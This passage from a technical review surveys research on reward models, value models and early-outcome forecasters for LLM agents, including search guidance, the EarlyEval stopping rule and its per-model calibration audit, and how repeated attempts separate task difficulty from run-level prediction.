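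*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) has the largest size difference between the model used for training and the model being steered. Xia, Fan and colleagues trained a reward model on runs by a Llama-3-8B agent in three simulated environments (web shopping, household tasks and science experiments), then applied it to Llama-3-70B in those three and six others. The larger model's average score rose by 12.6 points, from 62.4 to 74.9 after rounding. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 52.7 to 61.5, and that of AgentGen, a weaker agent, rose from 38.6 to 44.4.

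These results provide little evidence about forecasts from partial runs, because the reward model was choosing among five finished runs. The gains were also measured against a single run, which takes a fifth of the compute. A gain depends partly on how often the agent succeeds, so the larger gain for the 70-billion-parameter model doesn't mean that the reward model judged that model's runs better. A perfect judge choosing among five independent runs would add 47 points to the success rate of an agent that succeeds half the time, but only 31 points for an agent that succeeds a tenth of the time. The larger model's gains averaged 19 points in the three training environments and 8 points in the other six.

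Xia and colleagues scored partial runs of the 8-billion-parameter model in a beam search. The search raised the model's average only from 61.5 to 63.3, and it did worse than choosing among finished runs in four of the nine environments.

An acting model can also change because its training continues. In *ReST-RL*, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025) trained a value model on searches by Qwen3-8B, using only programming problems, and then trained the acting model for two more rounds. On 500 problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, the acting model's score without search rose from 0.118 to 0.565. The improved model scored 0.630 when guided by the old value model and 0.642 when guided by a new one trained on its own runs, a difference small enough to be chance with 500 problems. On BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, the scores were 0.476 without search, 0.496 with the old value model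 and 0.506 with the new one.

The old value model had learned to predict the original model's performance. If its forecasts were accurate for that model, they would be much too low for one that scores nearly five times as high. The search could still work because the ranking of the branches had apparently changed little.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a value model with 1.5 billion parameters could guide models of the same size or larger through long mathematical reasoning. The guided models were Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

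The training data partly separates the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of a difference in ability. Wang and colleagues cut solutions from four models of up to 32 billion parameters at random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model finish each one. The value model's training data included the larger models' writing, but the labels reflected only the small model's chances of finishing correctly.

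During the search, the acting model extends each partial solution in two ways, each with a block of 4,096 tokens, and the search keeps half of the results. A vote among the finished solutions, weighted by the value model's scores, then decides the answer. Wang and colleagues compared this method with a plain majority vote among the same number of solutions on four high-school competitions with 30 problems each.

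| Acting model | Solutions per problem | Majority vote | Guided search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% | 6.0 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% | 5.9 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 1.4 |

The gain for the 14-billion-parameter model is small, and on the 2025 AIME guided search scored lower than the majority vote (59.6% against 67.0%), a difference of about two problems out of 30. Wang and colleagues suggest that this model's reasoning may be too unlike the training data, and they recommend training new value models on rollouts from similarly capable models. The smaller number of solutions may also have reduced the gain.

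Guiding the 1.5-billion-parameter model with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave 40.2%, barely better than the 39.7% from a majority vote. Park and colleagues found this forecaster's scores far too high on AIME problems, and its ranking of these long solutions was apparently poor as well.

### Measuring progress with a different model

In all these experiments, the mismatch between the scorer and the acting model may be a disadvantage. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that using a different model can help. They measure a step by how much it changes the success probability of a separate model, which they call the prover. A step that raises the prover's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6 counts as progress of 0.2.

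They use the change because a high success probability may be due to earlier steps. Suppose one partial solution has a 0.60 chance and its next step lowers this to 0.55, while another has a 0.30 chance and its next step raises it to 0.50. A search with room for only one will keep the first, even though its latest step did harm. Setlur and colleagues therefore score a step as

q + αA

where q is the acting model's success probability after the step, A is the change in the prover's, and α sets the weight on progress. If the prover's chances change by the same amounts and α is 1, the scores become 0.50 and 0.70, and the search keeps the solution that is improving.

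If the prover is very weak or very strong, A is close to zero because the prover's chances of success barely change. A very weak prover fails after almost any step, so its chances stay near zero. A very strong prover can do all the remaining work itself, so its chances stay near one even after a useless step, such as restating the question.

One way to build a stronger prover is to give the acting model K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For an acting model with a 5% chance of success, the table compares a useless step, which leaves the chance at 5%, with a good step, which doubles it to 10%.

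| Attempts (K) | Prover's chance after the useless step | After the good step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A good prover must distinguish between the steps the acting model writes, and the steps that help the prover must be roughly the ones that help the acting model. Setlur and colleagues show that a prover weaker than the acting model can meet both conditions. In their tests with Google's Gemma 2 models, beam search with progress scores was over 8% more accurate than picking the best finished solution with a scorer trained on outcomes. It was also 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

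### Telling the forecaster which model is acting

The scorers in these search experiments receive no description of the model that will finish the run. Zhang and colleagues give V0 this description as a list of past questions, each marked by whether the model solved it. When the acting model changes, the user replaces the list and doesn't need to retrain V0.

The forecast takes three steps:

1. An existing language model with 0.6 billion parameters turns the new question and each past question into a list of 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning.
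2. A small trained network, the adapter, condenses each list into a row of features. A given column has the same meaning in every row.
3. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, reads 256 rows with known results and estimates the chance of success for the new row.

Zhang and colleagues trained only the adapter. Their main problem was that V0 could reduce its training error without accounting for how hard each question is. For example, if an acting model has solved 200 of its 256 past questions, V0 can do this by predicting success for every new question.

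They therefore added a ranking penalty like the one in *MASPRM*. It compares a solved question with a failed one for the same acting model, so raising all of that model's scores by the same amount doesn't reduce the penalty. Ranking alone doesn't produce accurate probabilities, so the training loss combines the ranking penalty (weight 0.25) with cross-entropy (weight 0.75), which penalises probabilities that differ from the observed success rates. On questions kept out of training, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.705, compared with 0.686 for cross-entropy alone and 0.578 for ranking alone.

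The training data came from three acting models, each saved at about 247 points during reinforcement learning. Success rates were measured over ten attempts per question. When V0 could have trained on the same questions with other versions of the acting model, its AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 during the first pass through the data. On questions it had never seen, its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.71. Conventional value models, updated alongside each acting model, scored only 0.51 to 0.56 on new questions.

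V0 was better at comparing versions of a model than at giving accurate probabilities. Given a new question and two saved versions, it correctly predicted which would do better in 80% to 90% of cases. The mean squared error of its probabilities on new questions was between 0.138 and 0.165, or a typical error of roughly 40 percentage points.

V0 makes its forecast before the run begins, so it can estimate how hard a question is for a particular model but can't detect that an attempt is going wrong. Zhang and colleagues leave forecasts during a run to future work.

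### What a gain in search proves

Some of the gain from a guided search comes from choosing better among the finished solutions. Wang and colleagues' guided search raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 39.7% to 45.7%. Using the value model only to weight the final votes raised it to 43.2%, more than half of that improvement. Similarly, Zhoubian and colleagues' score on APPS rose from 0.565 to 0.619 when the value model picked the best of 260 finished programs, and to 0.642 with a tree search that took about the same time.

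In *MASPRM*, the search with Qwen agents returned a ranked list of answers. On MATH, the top answer was correct for 51.8% of problems with the scorer and 42.5% without it, but the top five included a correct answer about equally often (60.5% with the scorer and 60.6% without). LogiQA shows the same pattern, so on these two benchmarks the scorer mainly moved correct answers up the list. On GSM8K and MMLU, it also brought more correct answers into the top five.

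Scoring partial runs still helps. When Wang and colleagues chose blocks at random and used the value model only for the final vote, the search did worse than the guided version. Yazdani and colleagues compared their scorer with one of the same size, trained on the same Qwen runs, that could score only finished runs. With Llama agents, the scorer for partial runs led by 0.8 to 3.3 points when choosing among five finished runs, and by 4.0 to 8.0 points in a tree search, where it could also score partial runs.

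These gains don't show that a scorer can predict a particular model's chance of success. If it reads only the text, it ranks the same branches in the same order for every acting model. When one scorer helps several models, the reason is probably that mostly the same branches are better for all of them, since a clear plan or a correct intermediate result helps almost any model. Wang and colleagues' value model may also have responded to length, because it learned to give lower scores to solutions likely to exceed the length limit. Up to half of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unguided solutions were unfinished, and guided search shortened its average solution by 12%.

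Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues (2026), in *QVal*, tested the scores without running a search or training an agent. They checked whether each method ranks possible actions in the same order as their Q-values, the expected results if a strong reference model takes over after each action. They compared 21 scoring methods in four environments, using six open-weight models. Simple prompting consistently did better than recent specialised methods. Researchers had previously judged many of those specialised methods by how well agents trained with them performed, which also depends on the rest of the training.

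QVal tests ranking more directly than an improvement in search results does, but it doesn't test whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Its Q-values are also based on a strong model finishing the run, so an action that leaves a difficult calculation for later may rank high and still be a poor choice for a weak agent. Researchers would need rollouts from several acting models, starting at the same branches, to find out how often this happens.

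## Outcome classifiers tested on coding agents they had never seen

A forecaster that stops runs at a fixed threshold needs accurate probabilities, not just the correct ranking that is enough for a search. Shi and colleagues built EarlyEval to stop runs early and record a predicted result, even for agents whose runs were not in its training data. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) checks the accuracy of the same design's probabilities separately for each model.

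### From old runs to a stopping rule

EarlyEval learns from runs that other agents have already finished on the same benchmark. The method has five steps:

1. Cut every finished run into prefixes, from the bare task description up to the whole run, and label each prefix with the run's final result. A run of T steps gives T + 1 prefixes, each with a weight of 1/(T + 1), so a long run counts no more than a short one. Runs of fewer than 10 steps drop out.
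2. Turn each prefix into as many as 517 numbers: 115 about the agent's behaviour, 320 that summarise text, and 82 about the reference solution, if the benchmark has one.
3. Train two ensembles of decision trees on these numbers. One estimates the probability of success and the other the probability of failure.
4. Rescale both sets of scores, using the results of runs kept out of step 3.
5. Score a new agent's run after every step. As soon as either probability reaches its threshold, stop the run and record that result. If neither does, the run finishes and the benchmark grades it as usual.

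The behavioural numbers include how many steps the agent has taken since its last edit, how many files it reads per edit, and whether fewer tests are failing over time. The reference numbers include the size of the correct fix and how much the agent's work overlaps with it.

The rescaling in step 4, called Platt scaling, turns a raw score s into

p = σ(a · logit(s) + b)

where logit(s) is the log-odds of s, σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and a and b are constants fitted to known results. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.5, a raw score of 0.97 becomes 0.91. Temperature scaling is the special case where b = 0. The extra constant lets Platt scaling move a score across 0.5.

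Because the two classifiers learn opposite targets from the same numbers, their probabilities should add up to about one. A single classifier with a high and a low threshold might therefore work as well. Shi and colleagues argue that success and failure show up in different behaviour, but they used both classifiers in every comparison, so they didn't test whether two work better than one.

### New agents on familiar tasks

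In a leave-one-agent-out test, researchers remove every run of one agent, train the classifiers on the other agents' runs, and use them to predict the removed agent's results. They repeat this for each agent. An agent here is a language model plus its scaffold, the software that prompts the model and carries out its commands.

Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 runs from three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, 16 models attempted the 500 software issues in the same scaffold. On TerminalBench, 37 agents with various combinations of model and scaffold attempted 89 command-line tasks. On Toolathlon, 22 models in one scaffold attempted 108 tasks that require many different software tools.

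The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified. The last column is the average size of the change, up or down, in an agent's resolve rate (the share of tasks it solves), in percentage points.

| Threshold | Runs called successes | Of these, correct | Runs called failures | Of these, correct | Steps saved | Change in resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50.0% | 88.3% | 28.9% | 87.4% | 63.4% | 4.1 |
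| 0.85 | 42.1% | 90.9% | 24.2% | 90.8% | 51.8% | 2.9 |
| 0.95 | 20.4% | 93.9% | 14.4% | 96.7% | 26.0% | 1.1 |
| 0.97 | 10.0% | 93.5% | 10.4% | 98.3% | 16.6% | 0.6 |

At the 0.95 threshold, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs and predicted the outcome correctly for 95% of those. It saved 26% of all steps and 33% of input tokens. The token saving is larger because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. EarlyEval stopped 14.4% of runs because it predicted they would fail. This saved 15.4% of all steps, so those runs would have been longer than average if they had continued.

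Resolve rates change little partly because wrong success calls and wrong failure calls offset each other. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, these figures mean about 102 success calls, of which 6 are wrong, and 72 failure calls, of which 2 or 3 are wrong. Together, these errors raise the number of tasks counted as resolved by about 4, or 0.8 percentage points. The benchmark grades the other 326 runs normally, so they add no error.

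The ranking of the 16 agents also barely changed. Its rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.991, where 1 means an identical order, and 13 agents kept their exact place. This suggests the forecasts are useful for ranking agents whose scores are far apart. They are less useful for comparing two versions of one agent that differ by a single point, because the forecasts alone can move a score by that much.

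The success forecasts were slightly too confident at the top of the scale. When the threshold was raised from 0.95 to 0.97, the share of success calls that were correct fell from 93.9% to 93.5%, although it should have risen. One possible reason is that Platt scaling calibrates scores for the average prefix, while the stopping rule acts on the first prefix to cross the threshold. Because the rule checks a noisy score dozens of times per run, it will sometimes stop on a score that is high by chance.

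The agents in this test were new to the classifiers, but the tasks weren't. For every SWE-bench issue, the training data included the results of up to 15 other agents, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising issues that most agents fail. Shi and colleagues removed each family of numbers in turn:

| Numbers removed | Runs stopped | Correct | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 95.0% | 26.0% |
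| Reference solution | 32.1% | 93.9% | 24.7% |
| Text | 35.9% | 94.5% | 26.5% |
| Behaviour | 23.4% | 94.7% | 16.4% |

EarlyEval can therefore work without a reference solution, which matters for benchmarks that don't publish one. The behavioural numbers contribute most to the savings. But the table doesn't show how much the classifiers rely on recognising tasks, because the text and the details of the reference solution can each identify a task, and each experiment removed only one of them. Researchers have since re-tested EarlyEval on repeated attempts at the same task, which can separate recognising the task from judging the attempt.

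Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned a Qwen language model with 0.5 billion parameters to forecast outcomes from the text of each run. At the same threshold, it stopped 18.7% of runs and was correct on 90.7% of those. The decision trees did better on both measures, but results from such a small model are weak evidence about what a larger one could do.

### A new model or a new scaffold

When one TerminalBench agent is left out of training, its model may still appear in the training data with another scaffold, and its scaffold with another model. Shi and colleagues therefore ran two stricter tests, one that removes every run by the test agent's model from the training data and one that removes every run in its scaffold. The table gives the share of calls that were correct, with the share of runs stopped in brackets.

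| Threshold | New model: success calls | New model: failure calls | New scaffold: success calls | New scaffold: failure calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 72.3% (7.7%) | 84.8% (36.8%) | 61.4% (14.6%) | 87.0% (23.4%) |
| 0.85 | 81.8% (3.4%) | 88.0% (26.8%) | 69.0% (6.2%) | 91.8% (11.2%) |
| 0.90 | 82.7% (1.6%) | 89.4% (19.3%) | 77.0% (2.8%) | 93.3% (5.1%) |

Moving to a new scaffold hurt the success forecasts more than moving to a new model did. At a threshold of 0.85, at least 85% of predictions of success should have been correct, but only 69% were in a new scaffold. Shi and colleagues say this is because the scaffold controls the timing of steps such as editing and testing, which the behavioural numbers measure.

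The failure forecasts were much more reliable. In a new scaffold, they were correct more often than the threshold required, although they stopped far fewer runs. On Toolathlon, at a threshold of 0.90, failure forecasts stopped 27.6% of runs and were correct 96.6% of the time, while the success classifier made no forecasts. However, failures are easier to forecast correctly when most runs fail, as about two thirds did in the TerminalBench collection that Cao used.

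For the rankings on these two benchmarks, Shi and colleagues used only the failure classifier. It can lower an agent's score but never raise it, and strong agents have the most successes to lose. In the new-model test, agents lost 2.0 points on average, but the OpenHands scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6. The rank correlation was still 0.959, although only 59% of the 37 agents kept their exact rank.

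### Checking each model separately

An average over agents can look good even when the forecasts are badly wrong for one of them. To check for this, Cao rebuilt the two classifiers without the reference-solution numbers and applied them to 4,989 runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified, with both thresholds at 0.95.

Cao calculates a signed calibration gap for each pair of model and classifier. The gap is the average probability the classifier gives when it stops a run, minus the share of those predictions that were correct. A positive gap means the classifier was overconfident. Runs that finish without being stopped are excluded. For GPT-5-mini, the success classifier stopped 235 runs with an average probability of about 0.97, but only 78.3% of them succeeded, so the gap was 0.186.

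Over all ten models, the gap for success calls was only 0.019. Fewer than a tenth of the 2,465 success calls were for GPT-5-mini runs, but those runs accounted for 51 of the 132 wrong calls. For the other nine models together, 96.4% of success calls were correct, almost exactly the share that the probabilities implied.

The gap for failure predictions was larger, at 0.106, but much of it came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Every run by that model counted as a success, so all 25 failure predictions for it were wrong. Without them, the overall gap falls to about 0.04.

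Part of any gap may come from differences in how often the models succeed. The success forecasts tended to be more overconfident for models that succeeded less often, and the failure forecasts for models that succeeded more often. Park and colleagues' MATH500 results showed a similar pattern for weaker models.

Cao corrected for this by multiplying the odds of each success forecast by the ratio of the new model's odds of success to the training models' odds. If the training models succeed 70% of the time and the new model 50%, their odds are 2.33 and 1, so the factor is 0.43 and a forecast of 0.95 becomes 0.89. Failure forecasts get the opposite adjustment. The correction doesn't change which runs stop. It also requires the new model's true success rate, so a developer could not use it on a model with unknown results. It reduced GPT-5-mini's gap from 0.186 to 0.142, so a low success rate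 explains only about a quarter of the error.

### Leaving out two models at once

The leave-one-agent-out design makes models harder to compare because each is tested with different classifiers. The classifiers for GPT-5-mini were trained on Claude Opus 4.6's runs, and vice versa. If the two models' gaps differ, the cause may be the models themselves or the difference in the classifiers' training data.

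Cao therefore left out two models at a time, trained one pair of classifiers on the other eight, and applied those classifiers to both left-out models on the same tasks. The classifiers and their calibration are identical for both models, so retraining can't explain a difference between the two models' gaps. With ten models, there are 45 possible pairs to leave out.

After the correction for success rates, the median difference between two models' gaps was 0.018 for success forecasts. For failure forecasts, it was 0.039 over the 35 pairs with enough stopped runs. Both medians were below 0.05, the minimum that Cao had set before the test for a broad difference between models.

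Each model appears in only nine of the 45 pairs, so one model with a huge gap would hardly affect these medians. Because the medians measure differences, they would be small even if the forecasts were too high by the same amount for every model.

To find exceptions, Cao looked at each model's own gap across its nine pairings. Two of the 20 combinations of model and classifier had a large gap that kept the same sign throughout:

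| | GPT-5-mini, success forecasts | Claude Opus 4.6, failure forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings with enough stopped runs | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Median gap | 0.138 | 0.111 |
| 95% interval | 0.117 to 0.159 | 0.051 to 0.149 |
| Gap in each half of the tasks | 0.118 and 0.149 | 0.087 and 0.114 |
| Gap at a threshold of 0.90 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gap at a threshold of 0.975 | 0.170 | too few stopped runs |

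The classifiers predicted success too often for GPT-5-mini and failure too often for Claude Opus 4.6. Both errors persisted across changes in the training models, the tasks and the threshold. But the pairings aren't independent tests, because all the pairings for a given model reuse the same runs of that model. Cao also chose these two combinations because their gaps were large, then measured the gaps again on the same data, which may exaggerate their size. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.6, because each pairing has only 32 to 40 failure predictions. A third combination, failure predictions for MiniMax M2.5, fell just short of Cao's cutoff of 0.08, so the number of exceptions depends partly on the cutoff.

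### What a gap of 0.14 does to a 0.95 threshold

Suppose a developer sets the threshold for predicting success at 0.95 and accepts that about 5 in 100 of those predictions will be wrong. If the forecasts for these runs average 0.95 but the actual success rate is 0.14 lower, only 81 in 100 runs succeed. The other 19 predictions are wrong, nearly four times as many as the developer accepted.

The results for GPT-5-mini were worse than the gap of 0.138 suggests, because that gap was calculated after a correction that a developer couldn't make. Of its 235 runs predicted to succeed, 51 (about 22%) failed. Counting those failures as successes would add about 10 percentage points to GPT-5-mini's resolve rate over 500 tasks, before subtracting any successes that the failure classifier had stopped by mistake. In Shi and colleagues' test, the resolve rate changed by an average of 1.1 points.

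A stricter threshold would not fix this. When Cao raised the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975, GPT-5-mini's gap grew from 0.113 to 0.170, because the probabilities went up but the share of correct calls didn't rise as much.

A more direct safeguard is to let some of the stopped runs finish. Among 50 success calls, six or more errors would occur about 4% of the time if the true error rate were 5%, and about 93% of the time if it were 19%. GPT-5-mini produced 50 success calls for roughly every 106 runs, so this check would take about a fifth of one pass over the benchmark. The same check may be impossible for failure calls, because Claude Opus 4.6 had only 41 of them in the whole benchmark.

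### The same models on TerminalBench

Cao repeated the audit on TerminalBench, with 15,889 runs by 29 models in a single scaffold, leaving out one model at a time. At the 0.95 threshold, 27 models had at least 20 failure calls, and their median absolute gap was only 0.010. The one clear exception was a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, for which the corrected forecasts were too low. They averaged 0.89, but all 23 failure calls were correct.

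Neither of the two earlier errors reappeared, but the test had little chance of detecting them. The success classifier made no calls for GPT-5-mini, even at a threshold of 0.90. For Claude Opus 4.6, there were 45 failure calls on only 14 tasks. The gap was 0.062, with an interval from −0.109 to 0.256, which includes both zero and the 0.111 from SWE-bench Verified.

The uncorrected forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 were still poor. Each of the 45 predictions of failure had a forecast probability of at least 0.95, but only 36 (80%) were correct. The gap between forecast and accuracy was therefore at least 0.15 before correction. The correction removes much of this gap by accounting for how often the model succeeds, but a developer testing a new model would see only the uncorrected forecasts.

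The two papers suggest that calibration usually carries over to a new model in a familiar scaffold with small errors, but the errors are occasionally large. Neither paper offers a way to predict which models will have large errors. A model's success rate is some indication, but measuring it requires finished runs, and it explained only part of GPT-5-mini's error.

The evidence about unseen model families is weaker still, because neither paper left out all the models from one developer. When Shi and colleagues removed GPT-5 from the TerminalBench training data, GPT-5-mini could remain. In all but one of the pairings for Claude Opus 4.6, the training data included Claude Opus 4.5. Training on a closely related model evidently doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts, and forecasts for a model from a new family could be less accurate.

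### Web agents and teams of agents

Researchers have mostly tested forecasters for other kinds of agent on acting models that also appeared in the training data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a small recurrent network to warn of failure on four benchmarks. The network updates a summary of the run after each step. Their data cover 17 scaffolds and 39 models, but they split the data by run, so every task in the test set also appears in training, and they held out no model or scaffold. They acknowledge that they did not measure performance on new tasks and agents.

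On TerminalBench, their training data included about 270 runs of each task. The version that forecasts eventual failure raised an alarm before the last step in 88% of failed runs and 11% of successful ones. That works out to alarms in about 63% of all runs, with 94% of the alarms correct. Shi and colleagues' failure classifier, tested on new models on the same benchmark, stopped 19% of runs and was correct on 89% of those. The methods and data also differ, but the contrast suggests that predicting failure may be much easier when the forecaster has been trained on runs from the same agents.

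Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, tested classifiers on new tasks, but not on a model that was missing from the training data. Five models carried out tasks on websites, and the researchers put all runs of the same task together in either the training data or the test data. Leaving whole categories of website, such as travel, out of the training data hardly changed the results when the amount of training data stayed the same.

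Pan and colleagues also label prefixes differently from EarlyEval. They had a language model find the key step in each failed run, the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and they count only prefixes that include that step as failing. If every prefix of a failed run counted as failing, the same sensible first click would get opposite labels in failed and successful runs. In 80% of 150 runs, the language model's choice was within one step of a human's.

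At a stopping threshold of 0.5, this change reduced the share of successful runs that the forecaster wrongly stopped from 87–93% to about 28%. Some of that drop would happen anyway, because the new labels mark fewer prefixes as failing and so lower the forecasts in general. Results at a fixed rate of wrong stops are more informative. When the forecaster could stop at most 20% of successful runs, it caught about 44% of failed runs at or after the key step.

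Key-step labels also make the forecaster estimate whether a run has already gone wrong, rather than how likely it is to succeed. A run on a very hard task counts as on track until the agent makes its error, even if the agent has almost no chance of finishing.

*Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict, from the text of a run, whether a team of agents will fail. Each training step finds a small change to the model's weights that makes its predictions worse, then trains the model to predict correctly despite that change. On a collection of runs called AFTraj-2K, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.958, using the highest score it gave before the run's last step. In a single comparison, the same model reached 0.937 without the weight changes and 0.962 with them, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most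 of the result.

The AFTraj-2K test runs come from the same collection as the training runs, so they don't test the forecaster on new acting models. The paper's results across model families are for different forecasters, Qwen in some experiments and Llama in others. Another test used a collection called StepShield and excluded some types of incident from training. In that test, the forecaster had to detect policy violations, which can occur even when an agent completes its task.

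The runs in AFTraj-2K are also cleaner than those in ordinary use. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues built the collection in *AgentForesight* (2026). They removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or strayed from their stated goal, and they created some of the failures by inserting an error into a successful run. The collection therefore has few runs in which an agent makes a mistake and recovers, and a forecaster is most likely to raise a false alarm on runs of that kind.

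The same researchers tested their 7-billion-parameter forecaster on runs from scaffolds absent from its training data. It identified the step with the decisive error 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 without special training. All the runs in that test had failed, so the test doesn't measure how often the forecaster would raise a false alarm in a new scaffold.

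## Repeated attempts at the same task: hard tasks or failing runs

Researchers need several runs of the same task by the same acting model, some successful and some not, to find out whether a forecaster detects runs that are going wrong or only recognises hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used more than 160,000 agent runs, most of them repeated attempts, to separate the two abilities.

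They start with two tasks from Django, a Python web framework. One agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easier one nine times and the harder one once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each run and gives it the success rate of its task, 0.9 or 0.1. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs. The table shows how many the predictor ranks correctly, with half credit for ties.

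| Successful run | Failed run | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | Harder task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Harder task | Easier task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Easier task | Easier task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Harder task | Harder task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| All | All | 100 | 90 |

The AUROC over all 20 runs, called the pooled AUROC, is 0.90. Within each task it is 0.50, because every run of a task has the same score. The predictor tells the two tasks apart well but cannot help identify the one attempt at the easier task that fails.

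### Why the pooled score says little about the run

The success–failure pairs behind an AUROC fall into two groups: those from the same acting model on the same task, and all the others. The pooled AUROC is therefore a weighted average:

pooled = w × within + (1 − w) × cross

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs have the same model and task, "within" is the AUROC for those pairs, and "cross" is the AUROC for the rest. In the Django example, w is 18/100, the within-task AUROC is 0.5 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. The weighted average is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

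With many tasks, w becomes tiny. Let S and F be the numbers of successes and failures for one combination of model and task. Then

w = Σ(S × F) / (ΣS × ΣF)

where each sum runs over all the combinations. If there are 500 combinations with identical numbers of successes and failures, w is 1/500, or 0.2%. Combinations that always succeed or always fail make it smaller still, because they add to the bottom of the fraction but not to the top. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was at most 0.068%, so more than 99.93% of the pairs compared runs of different tasks or by different models.

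At that weight, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1.0 would increase the pooled AUROC by only 0.0003 if nothing else changed. In practice, a forecaster that could spot failing runs would also rank many cross-task pairs better, so the pooled score would rise by more. But nobody could tell from the pooled score whether the improvement came from reading the run or from recognising the task.

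When one model attempts each task once, w is exactly zero, as Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, so the data can't provide a within-task AUROC. The paper finds the same confusion between difficulty and individual attempts in mathematics.

A good forecaster can have a within-task AUROC near 0.5. Suppose every run of a task still has a 60% chance of success after five turns. The best possible forecast is then 0.6 for every run, which is perfectly calibrated but has a within-task AUROC of 0.5. If half the runs have a 60% chance and the other half 40%, a forecaster that gives each run its true chance scores only 0.60. With chances of 80% and 40%, it scores 0.71. A within-task AUROC of 0.60 can therefore reflect a real but modest difference between runs.

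### Predicting results without looking at the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four sources of repeated runs. A model's results on a task are mixed if it succeeded at least once and failed at least once, and only mixed results contribute to the within-task AUROC.

| Source of runs | Acting models | Runs | Tasks | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% |
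| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% |

All of them contain coding tasks except LiveClawBench, which covers ten domains.

A run-blind predictor never sees the current run. The strongest one in the study, the difficulty oracle, scores each run by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the same task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on the Qwen3-Coder runs. Published AUROCs for forecasters that read the run are typically between 0.85 and 0.94.

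The oracle needs a small adjustment for the within-task comparison. If a model succeeds in nine of ten attempts, the success rate of the other nine attempts is 8/9 for each successful run and 9/9 for the failed one, so the failed run would get the best score. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore use the plain average within a task, which gives all ten runs the same score and an AUROC of 0.5.

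A new task has no record of repeated attempts, so the oracle can serve as a yardstick but not as a forecaster. A simple predictor that uses only the task description and the name of the code repository had pooled AUROCs of just 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.616 on the Qwen3-Coder runs. LiveClawBench offers better information before the run, because each task is labelled with a domain and one of three levels of difficulty. These labels alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826. Forecasters that read the early part of the run reached between 0.732 and 0.752, and their within-task AUROC was only 0.498 to 0.542.

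Another test on LiveClawBench measured how much the current run adds to past results. Predictions from the model's other attempts at a task had a pooled AUROC of 0.894, predictions from the complete current run had 0.726, and predictions from both had 0.923. Adding the current run to the other attempts left the Brier score at 0.103, so it improved the ranking slightly but not the overall accuracy of the probabilities.

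The problem also occurs outside coding. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the difficulty oracle had a median pooled AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent settings.

### What the first twenty turns reveal

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained classifiers on the first few turns to measure signals from the run itself. The inputs included message lengths, error words, repeated actions and the variety of tools used. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. The table shows the results for the SWE-agent runs.

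| Turns seen | Runs still going | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The within-task signal is almost absent after two turns but clear after twenty. But more than half of the runs have ended by then, and the rest may be easier to forecast. To check this, the researchers followed only the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. The AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the loss of short runs doesn't explain the growth up to that point. The researchers also trained a classifier specifically to rank attempts at the same task, which raised the AUROC after five turns only slightly, to 0.547.

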